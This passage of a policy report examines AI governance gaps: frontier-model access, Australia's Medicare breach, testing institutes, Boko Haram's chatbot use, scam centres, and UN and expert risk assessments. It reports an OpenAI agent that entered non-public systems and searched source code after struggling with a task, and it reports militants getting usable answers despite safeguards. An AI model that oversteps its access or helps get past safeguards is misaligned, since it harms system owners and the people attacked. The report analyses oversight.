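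Security is a strong reason to withhold the model itself and details of unrepaired flaws. It is a weaker reason to withhold how a company or government chooses who gets access, since that information would be of little use to an attacker. Anthropic could also tell the central bank of Ghana what the model can do and which common systems need urgent updates without giving it the model. Another motive for restricting access is to keep a technological lead. Anthropic argued in April that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead in AI technology", which is a reason to exclude some countries even if they would handle the model carefully.

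### The Medicare breach

Australia is rich and has its own AI safety institute, but it too depended on a foreign developer to learn what had happened on its own servers. On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Canberra), an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. When the agent had trouble getting the figure, it got into the non-public part of the service and searched system information and source code.

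*OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) relays most of OpenAI's account. The model was experimental and lacked some of the safeguards in the company's public products. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records. The company's models had also collected data from three other Australian bodies, in some cases only material that appears to have been public.

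Emails tabled in parliament show when OpenAI and Australian officials knew about the Medicare breach, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past training and test runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Agency staff read the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email arrived.

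| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had not documented the breach | 18 June to 12 August | 55 at most |
| OpenAI knew, but the Australian government did not | 12 August to 10 September | 29 at least |
| Services Australia had the email, but the Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute did not know | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

Public criticism focused on the 84 days before the email. A law requiring notice within three days of discovery would have shortened that delay by about 26 days. It would not have affected the first 55 days, when the company had not yet noticed the incident. To shorten that period, a government would have to require developers to monitor their agents during training, or improve the monitoring of its own servers.

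Australia also lost time. Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to the *Guardian*, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). OpenAI had offered to brief the agency twelve days earlier.

OpenAI's account also changed. In the email, it said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, and the details Gibson relays from this statement include the retrieval of credentials. Australian staff could check for themselves whether the flaw existed, but they needed OpenAI's records to find out what the agent had been trying to do.

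The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, similarly found that developers have the clearest view of their models' behaviour and emerging risks, and that OpenAI's notice was inadequate in timing and method. It also found that government procedures suited malicious hacking but were not designed to identify a novel incident of this kind. It recommended that the government consider mandatory incident reports with deadlines and explore placing Australian officials at AI companies.

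In November the Australian government announced a regulator to enforce standards on every frontier developer that wants to operate in the country. The standards would require developers to report incidents quickly, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that companies could face penalties for refusing to let the AI Safety Institute independently check their models. The head of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the people qualified to do this would come from.

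In a similar case earlier in the year, OpenAI agents took over a German wiki, and Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had written about it. Journalists made the German case public, while the emails came out through an Australian senator's request. Australia can also threaten to keep companies out of a market they want. Chad has far fewer paying customers, so a similar threat from its government would put less pressure on companies.

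### What independent testing needs

A government that does not want to rely on a developer's account has to test models itself or have someone it trusts do so. Testing takes computing power, skilled staff, a secure place to work, legal agreements and access to the model.

Anyone with an account can test a public chatbot, but those tests show how the model behaves with its safeguards on. To learn what it could do for someone who got around them, testers need a version with fewer safeguards, preferably before release. Fable and Mythos, for example, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Testers investigating an incident such as the Medicare breach would also need logs, which ordinary accounts don't provide.

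The cost depends on the test. TrustList gives the price of Mythos 5.2 as $8 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $40 per million output tokens. If testers asked 10,000 questions, with 500 tokens in each question and 2,000 in each answer (invented figures), they would pay $840. Testing an agent that works for hours costs much more. If each attempt used 5 million input tokens and 500,000 output tokens (also invented figures), 1,000 attempts would cost $60,000. A university in Nairobi could probably afford the first test, but could run it only if Anthropic approved its application.

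With closed models like these, the developer supplies the computing power and includes it in the price. Testers of downloadable models must own or rent hardware. Talita Dias of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, reports that only 33 countries host data centres capable of training or running AI. Dias's *Closing the AI Assurance Divide* examines *AI assurance*, which means assessing whether a system is trustworthy and communicating the result. It draws on interviews with 20 practitioners in East and Southeast Asia, Latin America and Africa, many of whom described the lack of computing power as a major obstacle.

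Staff may be harder to find than hardware, because existing tests often need reworking. Dias describes how evaluators in India adapted a standard bias test that covers race, religion and several other characteristics but not caste. They checked the question templates by hand, had people confirm that each made sense in India, translated them into seven languages and had translators verify the results. They then had to develop new measures before they could begin the first experiment. Someone who can do this work is also likely to have offers from better-paying technology companies.

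Testing institutes need secure facilities because a good test can produce dangerous results. An institute that held a list of unrepaired flaws would be an obvious target, and a leak could do more harm than the test prevented. Anthropic's Glasswing partners must meet its security requirements before they get access. Security may be the hardest condition for an institute in a poor country to meet, since it involves vetted staff, protected networks and probably a separate building.

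The legal agreements settle who may see the results, what testers may publish and whether the developer can end the arrangement. They also have to cover the information that testers give the developer. Anthropic keeps customers' data from Fable for 30 days to study attempts to get around the safeguards, so a government that wanted to ask questions based on secret intelligence would need different terms. Even a good contract with the company would not protect testers from another order like the one in June.

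Dias found further obstacles in developing countries, including gaps in regulation, weak market incentives and fear of diplomatic backlash. Twenty interviews are enough to identify such problems but not to establish how many countries could test a frontier model today.

### The network of AI safety institutes

Governments formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024 to share some of this work. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in late 2025. India, which was not a founding member, announced its own institute in January 2025, with the work spread across universities and other research bodies.

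Kenya was the only African country among the network's founders, and the only one that is not rich. Orembo sees its membership as an encouraging first step, along with a *regulatory sandbox* in which Kenya's Communications Authority supervises new AI applications. But Kenya still needs the technical capacity to test imported frontier models and contribute its own benchmarks. Orembo wrote in July 2026 that very few Global South countries took part in the network.

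Members of the network can compare methods, influence what it studies and join shared exercises, such as the multilingual tests that included Swahili. Orembo argues that countries outside the network lack a say in the safety agenda and miss a chance to test foreign systems. The loss of testing access is smaller than this suggests, because membership gives no right to unreleased models. Institutes get those through voluntary arrangements with companies.

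Membership probably helps a country build expertise and contacts, but a developer can still decide whom to tell first. In 2026, Australia's institute heard about the Medicare breach nine days after OpenAI's email, even though Australia was a founding member. Indian organisations reportedly got access to Mythos Preview in June of that year, although India was not a founder.

### A regional institute under the African Union

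Orembo's proposed regional institute would pool Africa's scarce testing expertise and build on two African Union policies, the Data Policy Framework and the Continental AI Strategy. Civil society groups would have a central role, since they work with the people affected and often encounter harms before any official reporting system records them. Orembo also wants international benchmarks to include African languages and conditions, and future scientific assessments to use African findings.

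Pooling would save a lot of money. Suppose, with invented figures, that a capable national team needs 15 specialists at $60,000 a year each, plus $600,000 a year for computing and secure premises. Each team would cost $1.5 million a year, so 54 teams would cost $81 million and need 810 specialists. A regional institute with 60 specialists and $2.4 million for computing and premises would cost $6 million a year.

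However, 60 specialists could not cover the continent's languages, which number between 1,500 and 3,000 by the estimates Dias cites. The institute would need partners in each country to write prompts and judge responses. Politics could also slow it down, because member governments would have to agree on where to put it and how to pay for it, and some would not want it to examine their surveillance systems.

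The cheaper alternative for African governments is to rely on what the existing institutes publish. This is often sensible for risks that come from the model itself, since the findings hold in any country. The governments would mainly need a few experts to interpret the findings and pass on warnings.

But published results have gaps that outsiders cannot fill. A safety institute may have to withhold details for security reasons or under its agreement with the developer, and it chooses tests to suit its own government's concerns. British testers have little reason to find out whether a credit model excludes market traders in Kampala. A regional institute could study such questions without access to a model like Mythos, using public chatbots, models that anyone can download and systems that African agencies have bought.

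An institute that began by studying deployment risk would therefore get more for its money than one that tried to copy Britain's. It might later get some access to frontier models, because developers would find its results on safeguards in Hausa or Amharic useful. But this is far from certain, and an American export order could still block that access.

A regional institute could also receive warnings from developers. OpenAI's email to Australia went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and a developer with urgent news for an African ministry might not find even a public inbox. The institute could run a single contact point, staffed day and night, with current telephone numbers for the responsible officials in each country. This would not need a computing cluster and could open before the institute hired any testers.

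## Armed groups in the Lake Chad Basin and scam centres in Southeast Asia

Developers can also receive warnings from Africa. In July 2026 a Cambridge researcher published former members' accounts of how Boko Haram, the jihadist movement that has fought the Nigerian state since 2009, had used commercial chatbots in its attacks. Iradukunda offers this case, among others, as an early warning for other regions. This raises the questions of whether harm that grows where few people monitor it reaches other places, and whether better local evidence would have stopped it. Online fraud run from Southeast Asia is a useful second case because many of its victims live abroad.

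### What the former fighters described

The accounts come from *“God has helped us, and so will AI”*, a report by Antonia Juelich that the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published on 10 July. The report is based on 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in northeast Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) dates the interviews to summer 2025 and early 2026. The interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists who were last involved in 2024, ADF Magazine reports.

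Boko Haram has two rival factions: Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which belongs to the Islamic State network, and a group usually called JAS. Former members of both said their faction had set up a specialist AI unit. These units had between five and 20 people, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*, though one former commander described a unit of 23. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the chatbots themselves and instead sent their questions to the unit or a commander.

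The former members said the units consulted ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek about planning, logistics, captured equipment and explosives, and used them after attacks to work out what had gone wrong. Some questions were harmless in themselves. Others were requests that safeguards should block, but trained members often got answers anyway. The group's use of AI remained conventional, though some interviewees were open to mass-casualty weapons.

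Researchers had missed this largely because they relied on traces that militants leave in internet forums and Telegram groups, which pointed to propaganda (France 24, *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*, 2026). Unlike a propaganda video, which is meant for the public, a commander's question to a chatbot is visible only to the people in the room and perhaps the developer. In June 2025, GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology, described terrorist use of AI in Africa as emerging, "with little sophistication", although the interviewees' account suggests the training had begun about two years earlier.

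The interviews are good evidence of organised AI use. Rival factions gave similar accounts, and Juelich averaged more than one interview per person, so she could revisit some of their claims. But the 27 interviewees were people who agreed to talk, not a random sample of a secretive movement. Their accounts cannot show what share of its attacks involved AI, or how well the advice worked in cases they did not remember as successes.

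### How much capability AI added

To measure what AI added, one would need to know:

added capability = result with AI − result the same group would have achieved without it

Nobody observed the second term, and the report does not try to estimate it. HSToday notes that the report also does not claim AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. This is hard to reconcile with a passage quoted by ASIS International, which says that parallel improvements in areas such as recruitment, procurement and communication allowed drone attacks that were "impossible with any single enhancement alone".

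Along with the AI training, foreign operatives brought laptops, paid subscriptions and their own experience, any of which could have contributed to a better attack afterwards. One former fighter credited AI with the lesson that it sometimes makes sense to send 20 fighters instead of 200, but ISWAP also had experienced human advisers in its camps who could have given the same advice.

Attack statistics also do not show how much AI has helped ISWAP. The group's attacks rose from 20 in 2024 to 92 in 2025, according to Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning*. But most of the interviewees' evidence concerns 2023 and 2024, so if AI contributed a lot to the rise, it did so after a delay. ActsSocial's *Digital Shadows* reports that ISWAP also began using armed drones for direct attacks in April 2025. Some former members said that AI had helped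 with drones too, so the effects of AI and drones are hard to separate.

CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". The interviews are fairly consistent with this. Small improvements in armed groups' capabilities can still lead to deaths, but they are much harder to detect in a count of attacks than a new kind of weapon.

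Some of this caution is missing from the OECD's incident monitor entry on the report, *Boko Haram Uses AI Chatbots to Enhance Bomb-Making and Attack Tactics* (2026), dated the day after the report was published. The entry's machine-written summary states that AI "directly improved" the group's capabilities. An assessor who read only the entry would not know that this is still an open question.

### How the developers responded

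In the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), OpenAI said that its policies prohibit terrorist activity, its systems are designed to refuse requests related to building weapons, and it can disable accounts and work with law enforcement. Anthropic pointed to automated safeguards, threat intelligence teams and outside partnerships, and said that no company could counter such threats alone. In their published replies, neither company said whether its staff had noticed the group's accounts at the time.

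AI companies also said that their safeguards had improved significantly since 2024, according to ASIS International. The report did not test current models, so it cannot be used to rebut this, but other tests give reason to doubt it. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* presents what the organisation calls the first benchmark built for terrorist misuse. Across 27 leading models, about a third of responses gave a would-be attacker usable help. In November the US Government Accountability Office reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable attack plans for its investigators, according to Juelich. These results show that a hazard remains, but not what an armed group in Borno, the Nigerian state at the centre of the insurgency, could do with the answers.

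### From first signs to an international response

On 6 December 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's release, a user of a chat server run by Islamic State claimed to have asked the chatbot how best to establish a caliphate, according to CREST's *Technology evolves the tactics*. Training for ISWAP began in about 2023. *Unseen advances quiet offensives* (July 2025), a study of ISWAP's resurgence, called military and policy responses largely reactive and insufficiently informed. In February 2026, UN officials warned the Security Council that Islamic State and its affiliates were making more use of advanced AI, according to an Al Jazeera article reposted in the Dominican Republic Post's *‘Just ask Grok’* (2026). Detailed public documentation followed in July 2026, roughly three years after the training began.

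The response since then has mainly been tests, statements and proposals. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) describes growing calls for the United States and China to discuss misuse by armed groups in their AI talks. That would make sense, because Boko Haram used chatbots from both countries, and stricter safeguards in one would do little if the other's products stayed easy to misuse.

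Armed groups around Lake Chad learned to use AI from outsiders, which complicates Iradukunda's argument because the knowledge did not develop there unseen and then spread. Islamic State operatives brought it in, and JAS received training through different jihadist contacts. The report's inference that similar training has probably reached other affiliates is based on Islamic State's practice of spreading technical skills across its branches. Iradukunda gives the precedent of Islamic State's Somali branch, which tested commercial drones and shared what it learned. The Nigerian evidence is therefore valuable abroad for what it shows about a wider network, but the case for onward spread rests on how that network usually operates, not on a documented attack elsewhere.

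### Fraud that crossed borders

The spread of scam centres is well documented. These are compounds, mostly in Cambodia, Myanmar and Laos, where workers defraud strangers online, often by feigning romance and then recommending a fake investment. Criminals hold many of the workers by force. In August 2023 the UN human rights office cited estimates that at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia might be held this way.

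AI helps scam centres write fluently in a victim's language, invent profiles and disguise faces on video calls. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) reported in October 2024 that mentions of deepfakes in the criminal online markets it monitored had risen by more than 600%. These mentions are advertising and discussion, so the increase does not measure how much fraud involved deepfakes. The percentage also does not show how common the mentions were, since a rise from 10 to 70 would be an increase of 600%.

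UNODC's *Inflection Point* (April 2025) reports that the scam industry has expanded into Africa, South America and the Pacific, partly to protect itself against raids in Southeast Asia. Two months later, Interpol, the international police organisation, reported that traffickers had brought people from 66 countries into scam centres. The harm crosses borders because the centres defraud people, recruit workers and open branches abroad.

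The warnings go back several years:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2021–2022 | Journalists in Cambodia, including the local outlet VOD, report on compounds that hold workers by force |
| July 2022 | The US State Department moves Cambodia to the lowest category in its trafficking report |
| February 2023 | Cambodia's government revokes VOD's licence over an unrelated article |
| June 2023 | Interpol issues a global warning about trafficking into scam centres |
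| October 2024 | UNODC describes the industry's growing use of AI |
| February 2025 | Thailand cuts electricity, fuel and internet links to compounds across the border in Myanmar |
| October 2025 | The United States and Britain impose sanctions on Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate |
| November 2025 | Interpol's member countries adopt a resolution against scam centres |

### What the loss estimates measure

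Estimates of the money involved are large and hard to compare. Besides UNODC, the main sources include the US Treasury, the FBI and the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), which published an estimate in 2024.

| Source | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| UNODC | $18–37 billion in 2023 | Losses to online fraud in East and Southeast Asia |
| USIP | $43.8 billion a year | Takings of scam centres in Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar |
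| US Treasury | At least $10 billion in 2024 | Americans' losses to scams based in Southeast Asia |
| FBI | $5.8 billion in 2024 | Reported losses to cryptocurrency investment fraud, wherever the fraudsters were |

Adding these figures would count some of the same dollars twice. The FBI's figure has the clearest basis because it is a total of complaints, but it leaves out victims who are too ashamed to report and includes fraud from other regions. Estimating the centres' takings requires the number of workers and the average amount each one brings in, and outsiders can't measure either. Two sets of invented inputs, both of which would look plausible to an outsider, show how far estimates can differ. If 200,000 workers each take $300 a day for 300 days a year, the total is $18 billion. If 300,000 workers each take $500 a day over the same number of days, it is $45 billion.

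None of the four estimates isolates AI's contribution. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, reported in January 2026 that scam operations with visible links to sellers of AI tools took about 4.5 times as much money as those without. AI may have made these operations more profitable, but big gangs can also afford more tools of every kind. A comparison of the same gangs before and after they bought AI tools would be more convincing.

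### Missing evidence and unused evidence

When an assessor says that a danger went unnoticed, the evidence may have been *missing*, meaning that nobody in a position to act had it, or *unused*, meaning that somebody in that position had it and neither acted nor passed it on. More research helps when evidence is missing but may achieve nothing when it is unused.

The evidence about scam centres was mostly unused. By the end of 2022, the Cambodian press and the State Department had reported that the compounds existed and held people by force. The compounds' use of AI tools became known later, but earlier news about deepfakes seems unlikely to have moved officials who had not acted on reports of captivity.

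In the Boko Haram case, the public and most researchers lacked the evidence until 2026, but developers had processed the group's questions on their own servers. It is not known whether their staff recognised the users as fighters. Developers would have no record of questions put to downloaded models, such as some versions of DeepSeek.

Nigerian officials may also have had a chance to find out earlier, since Borno runs a reintegration programme for former fighters. Suppose that one former fighter in four knew about the AI units (an invented share). If officials asked 20 of them and all answered honestly, the chance of hearing about the units at least once would be:

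1 − 0.75²⁰ ≈ 99.7%

But if only one in ten of those who knew would admit it to an official, the chance falls to about 40%, and officials would need to question about 120 people to reach 95%. Juelich, who had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade, told France 24 that the interviews still required a lot of trust-building. To get this information, a programme would probably do better to support a few trusted interviewers than to add a question to every intake form.

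### Conflict and weak policing as the cause

Another explanation is that both harms grew because states were too weak or unwilling to act, and that knowledge had little to do with it. Boko Haram had been fighting for 13 years before ChatGPT existed. Some of the largest scam compounds are in militia-controlled parts of Myanmar, and powerful people have protected others.

This explanation also accounts for the thin evidence. War gives armed groups room to operate and keeps researchers and journalists away, and an official who protects a scam compound has reason to discourage reporting on it. Thin monitoring and serious harm would then occur in the same places even if neither caused the other, so a map showing both would not prove that more monitoring reduces harm.

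The timing of action offers a rough test. If missing knowledge had been the main obstacle, governments should have acted soon after journalists documented the compounds. The largest moves came when inaction began to threaten the interests of those who could act. In late 2023, under pressure from China, authorities and armed groups in northern Myanmar handed over tens of thousands of suspects. Thailand cut the power in February 2025, a month after the abduction of the Chinese actor Wang Xing had alarmed Chinese tourists. In both cases, officials had known about the compounds for years, so the rival explanation fits scam centres better.

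This argument is less convincing for the chatbots in Nigeria, because some of the people who could act were not in Nigeria. A developer can strengthen its safeguards without controlling territory in Borno, just as a bank in Ohio can delay a suspicious transfer whether or not Cambodia raids the compound that will receive it. But the developer needs to know whom the safeguards have to withstand. Evidence from 2024 could have led companies to test their models against organised groups with trainers instead of lone users, though it would probably not have ended the insurgency or stopped most of the attacks.

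Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that the relevant information is scattered among intelligence agencies, companies and independent researchers. She proposes a "fusion center" where government officials with security clearance and company representatives could combine this information and test models in secret. This would help when one party holds evidence that another needs. But officials in Abuja and researchers in Maiduguri, the capital of Borno, are unlikely to hold American clearances, so the centre would need another way to include the people closest to the former fighters and share its warnings with them.

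## The UN Scientific Panel and the International AI Safety Report

Hersman's fusion center would mainly serve people with security clearances. Most governments have to rely on public assessments, chiefly the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, and the preliminary report of the UN's scientific panel. Because both summarise existing research, neither can describe a harm that nobody has studied. They differ in authorship and scope.

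### Mandates and authors

More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated an advisory panel to comment on it. The independent writers decide the final text, so it does not need approval from the governments that nominated advisers.

The UN General Assembly chose the UN Panel's members more directly. On 12 February 2026 it approved all 40 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the South Centre (2026), an organisation of developing countries. The members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They first met on 3 March and published their preliminary report on 1 July.

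| | International AI Safety Report 2026 | UN Panel's preliminary report |
|---|---|---|
| Source of mandate | Bletchley summit, 2023 | UN General Assembly, 2025 |
| Experts | More than 100, plus an advisory panel | 40 |
| Scope | Risks of the most capable general-purpose systems | Benefits and risks of AI in seven domains, from basic science to child safety |
| Disagreement | Independent writers settle the text | Members broadly agree but need not endorse every point |
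| Evidence | Existing research | Existing research |

The UN Panel's rule on disagreement allows its 40 members to publish one text quickly, but readers cannot learn from the rule which points a member rejected. The General Assembly also confined the Panel to non-military matters. An armed group's questions to a chatbot about explosives could count as military or non-military, and having more members from the Lake Chad Basin would not resolve this.

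The two assessments are not independent. Bengio also co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa. The Panel cites the *International AI Safety Report* for several of its main points, including the evidence dilemma and the observation that safety assurance depends largely on developers' goodwill. When the two reports agree, it may be because one relied on the other.

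### Where the UN Panel's members come from

The UN Panel's report lists a country for each member. The table groups the members by continent, with Türkiye under Asia and Russia under Europe, and compares each group with its continent's approximate share of the world's population.

| Region | Members | Share of members | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 12 | 30% | 59% |
| Europe | 12 | 30% | 9% |
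| Africa | 8 | 20% | 18% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 10% | 8% |
| United States and Canada | 3 | 7.5% | 5% |
| Oceania | 1 | 2.5% | 1% |

Africa has a fifth of the seats on the UN panel, slightly more than its share of the world's people, but only about 1.3% of the incidents in the OECD's monitor. The General Assembly could correct an imbalance in seats with a single vote, whereas correcting the imbalance in recorded incidents would take journalists, researchers and regulators years. Population is only a rough standard for the makeup of a scientific body, and a member's listed country is not necessarily where they work.

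### The gaps each report describes

In its chapter on findings, the Panel adds to its remark about high-income, English-language settings that economic studies are biased towards advanced economies, large firms and formal work. Its later section on evidence gaps lists seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions:

- whether AI's productivity gains on single tasks add up across an economy
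- effects on the labour market
- chemical and biological misuse by non-state groups
- effects on the environment and resources
- the global supply chain for AI
- whether governance instruments work
- effects on individuals and on society over time

The UN Panel's list does not include geography. The Panel calls the listed areas examples, so it does not deny that geography matters, but the omission makes the list less useful. For example, the entry on labour says that current research does not allow a clear conclusion. A research funder who read only that entry might pay for another study of American payrolls. If the entry had added that the measured effects come mainly from rich countries with formal employment, the funder might have paid for a study of market traders in Kampala instead.

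The UN Panel plans to produce thematic briefs, consult scientists and governments, and consider what governments ask for at the UN's Global Dialogue. Its plans do not include collecting data in countries with little evidence, partly because its General Assembly mandate, as the South Centre notes, is to analyse existing research. But it could still name the studies it most needs. It comes close to doing this for languages, where it asks for targeted investment, public datasets and new benchmarks.

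Bengio and colleagues emphasise gaps in the evidence on how common misuse is, how well tests predict real-world results, and what developers do not disclose. These gaps could affect any country, but an assessor in Niger would also need to know which of them are worse there than in Chicago.

### Which places the cited studies cover

The UN Panel's references give some idea of how far its evidence follows the pattern it describes. The opening of its findings chapter and the next four sections cover measurement, the concentration of AI development, uneven outcomes and the divide between countries. The reference list has 56 works for this part, numbered 19 to 74. The table assigns a work to a place if its title or the UN Panel's description of it links it to one.

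| Place studied | Works | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2 | Industrial use of AI; jobs of young workers |
| Denmark | 1 | Employment, hours and wages |
| European Union | 1 | Rules for reporting incidents |
| Africa | 2 | Language model performance; medical translation |
| Global South as a whole | 2 | Human rights; AI literacy |
| Several regions, the whole world or no stated place | 48 | Model tests, methods, reviews and worldwide counts |

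Most of the works are not about any particular place, which is reasonable for papers on risks that come from the model itself, such as its ability to deceive testers. The pattern in the rest is more worrying. All three works that measure effects on workers or firms in an identifiable country come from the United States and Denmark, and both African works test how well systems handle languages. No title mentions China, India or a Latin American country.

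This count is crude. Titles often omit the location of a study. *Large language models, small labor market effects* uses Danish data, but the country is named only in the UN Panel's text, not in the title. The same is probably true of many of the 48 works. The count also depends on which sections are included, as the next one cites the eye-screening programme in India. And it covers only part of one report, so it cannot show whether Bengio and colleagues draw on a wider or narrower set of countries.

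Counting references also does not show whether they support the claims they are cited for. The UN Panel, perhaps because of a numbering error, cites a dataset of cultural stereotypes for its statement that the Global South is disproportionately vulnerable to AI misuse.

The UN Panel could do a better count with fairly little work. Its report has more than 380 references. Someone with the full papers could record the countries studied in about 32 hours, assuming, for illustration, five minutes per paper. The report could then list those countries beside each finding, so that a minister in Accra could see whether any of the evidence came from West Africa.

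### What diverse members can change

Members from more countries can find studies that others would miss. Joyce Nakatumba-Nabende, a computer scientist at Makerere University in Uganda, described her appointment as an opportunity to "bring scientific evidence from the Global South", according to the Canadian research funder IDRC. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 good studies of AI's effects exist, of which 20 are from Africa, and that a panel without African members would find only 10 of the 20. Finding the other 10 would double Africa's share of the evidence from 1% to 2%, but researchers would have to carry out about 195 new African studies for that share to match Africa's 18% of the world's population.

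Members can also change which questions a report covers. The Panel notes that an AI-powered scam in East Africa might use mobile money and local languages, and safeguards designed for other markets may not fit it. Someone who has used mobile money is more likely to think of this. Even without local figures, the same person could warn colleagues that a study of salaried workers leaves out most people in Kampala.

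However, a diverse panel may adopt categories from elsewhere. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) traces the UN Panel's definition of AI to earlier wording by the OECD and the European Union, and argues that the new version makes the people who design and train AI systems less visible. He acknowledges that the report elsewhere blames harm mainly on design and deployment decisions, so the definition did not stop the Panel from making that point. Familiar wording also makes the report easier to compare with existing laws. Still, the definition suggests that 40 people with four months to write a report will borrow much of its framework.

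### Caste and other risks on an Indian list

In India, local researchers have drawn up their own categories of AI risk. In *ASTRA*, Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues (2026) list AI safety risks for India, with a focus on public digital services. They collected Indian cases first and then grouped them into categories, whereas existing lists usually start from categories in earlier literature. They consider the best-known list, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI Risk Repository, to be largely Western in origin.

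Their most distinctive category is caste bias, which they say is absent from Western lists. A credit model that learns mainly from the records of upper-caste city dwellers may treat their financial habits as the sign of a trustworthy borrower. Caste also creates an unusual privacy problem, because many Indians use initials to avoid revealing their caste, and a system that worked out the full surname could expose it.

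One could object that a general heading such as "unfair discrimination" already covers caste. In principle it does, but an auditor tests for particular groups. Suppose a lender receives 600 applications from upper-caste people and approves 60% of them, and receives 400 from people of disadvantaged castes and approves 35%. If half of each group are women and the model treats the sexes alike, the results are as follows (all figures are invented):

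| Group | Applications | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 250 | 50% |
| Women | 500 | 250 | 50% |
| Upper castes | 600 | 360 | 60% |
| Disadvantaged castes | 400 | 140 | 35% |

An auditor who compared men with women would find no difference and might pass the model. The 25-point gap appears only if someone thinks to compare castes, as the evaluators in Dias's interviews did when they adapted a bias test for India. But the auditor also needs to know each applicant's caste, which the lender may not have recorded and the applicant may not want to disclose. The new category therefore suggests a useful study, but researchers may lack the data to do it.

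Aggarwal and colleagues also want to count lost benefits as a risk. In their view, a farming app that helps large farms has failed in its public purpose if smallholders lack the connection to use it. Incident databases probably wouldn't record this failure, because nothing has visibly gone wrong. Counting lost benefits could make "risk" cover every disappointing project, but it fits a country where the state uses AI largely to deliver services.

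The list has its own weaknesses. So far it concentrates on education and lending, and several entries are imagined scenarios. The researchers say that records of AI harm in India are insufficient. They also propose counting something as a safety risk only if a new version of the AI could conceivably reduce it. Some entries fail this test, such as power cuts that interrupt lessons on a smart board. Local experts can evidently add important categories but still have trouble deciding what counts as a safety risk.

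### What 272 experts considered most dangerous

Where measurements are missing, assessors often ask experts for their judgment. The largest recent exercise is a *Delphi study*, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. For each of 24 risks, the experts rated how likely and severe the harm would be over the next five years, and judged who was most vulnerable and who should act.

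They considered these five risks the most severe:

- dangerous capabilities in AI systems
- competition between developers or states
- weapons and cyberattacks
- concentration of power
- false information

Experts gave dangerous capabilities an average severity of 3.49 out of 5 and a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm, with a margin of error from 16.9% to 26.4%. They rated competition equally severe but gave it a 16.6% chance of catastrophe. They judged that 18 of the 24 risks would have at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if organisations and governments took no further measures specific to AI. With practical countermeasures, five would still be above 10%, including environmental harm and the combination of inequality and unemployment. Incident databases rarely capture slow harms like these, so expert judgement adds information that the databases lack.

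The percentages may be less alarming than they sound, because "catastrophic" could mean either over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. The United States Institute of Peace estimates that scam centres in Southeast Asia take that much money in less than two and a half years, though AI's share is unknown. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent and that the averages express experts' beliefs, not measured frequencies. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design but did not influence the analysis.

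The study provides little evidence about which countries are most at risk because experts assessed vulnerability by sector and by type of actor. They named information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors, and AI users and the general public as the most vulnerable actors. A user in Oslo and a user in rural Niger count as the same type of actor. The experts also rated a fixed list of 24 risks from the Massachusetts repository, so they could mention caste in their comments but could not score it.

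Averages also dilute knowledge that only a few people have. Suppose 10 of the 272 experts have seen a serious local harm and rate it 5, while the other 262 have not seen it and rate it 2. The average is 2.11, barely above the 2 it would have been without the ten. A Delphi study can correct this if the ten explain their ratings and persuade the others in the next round. Even if they persuade no one, publishing the results by region would help, since a high rating from one region would be visible.

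### The Geneva Dialogue and the 118 countries

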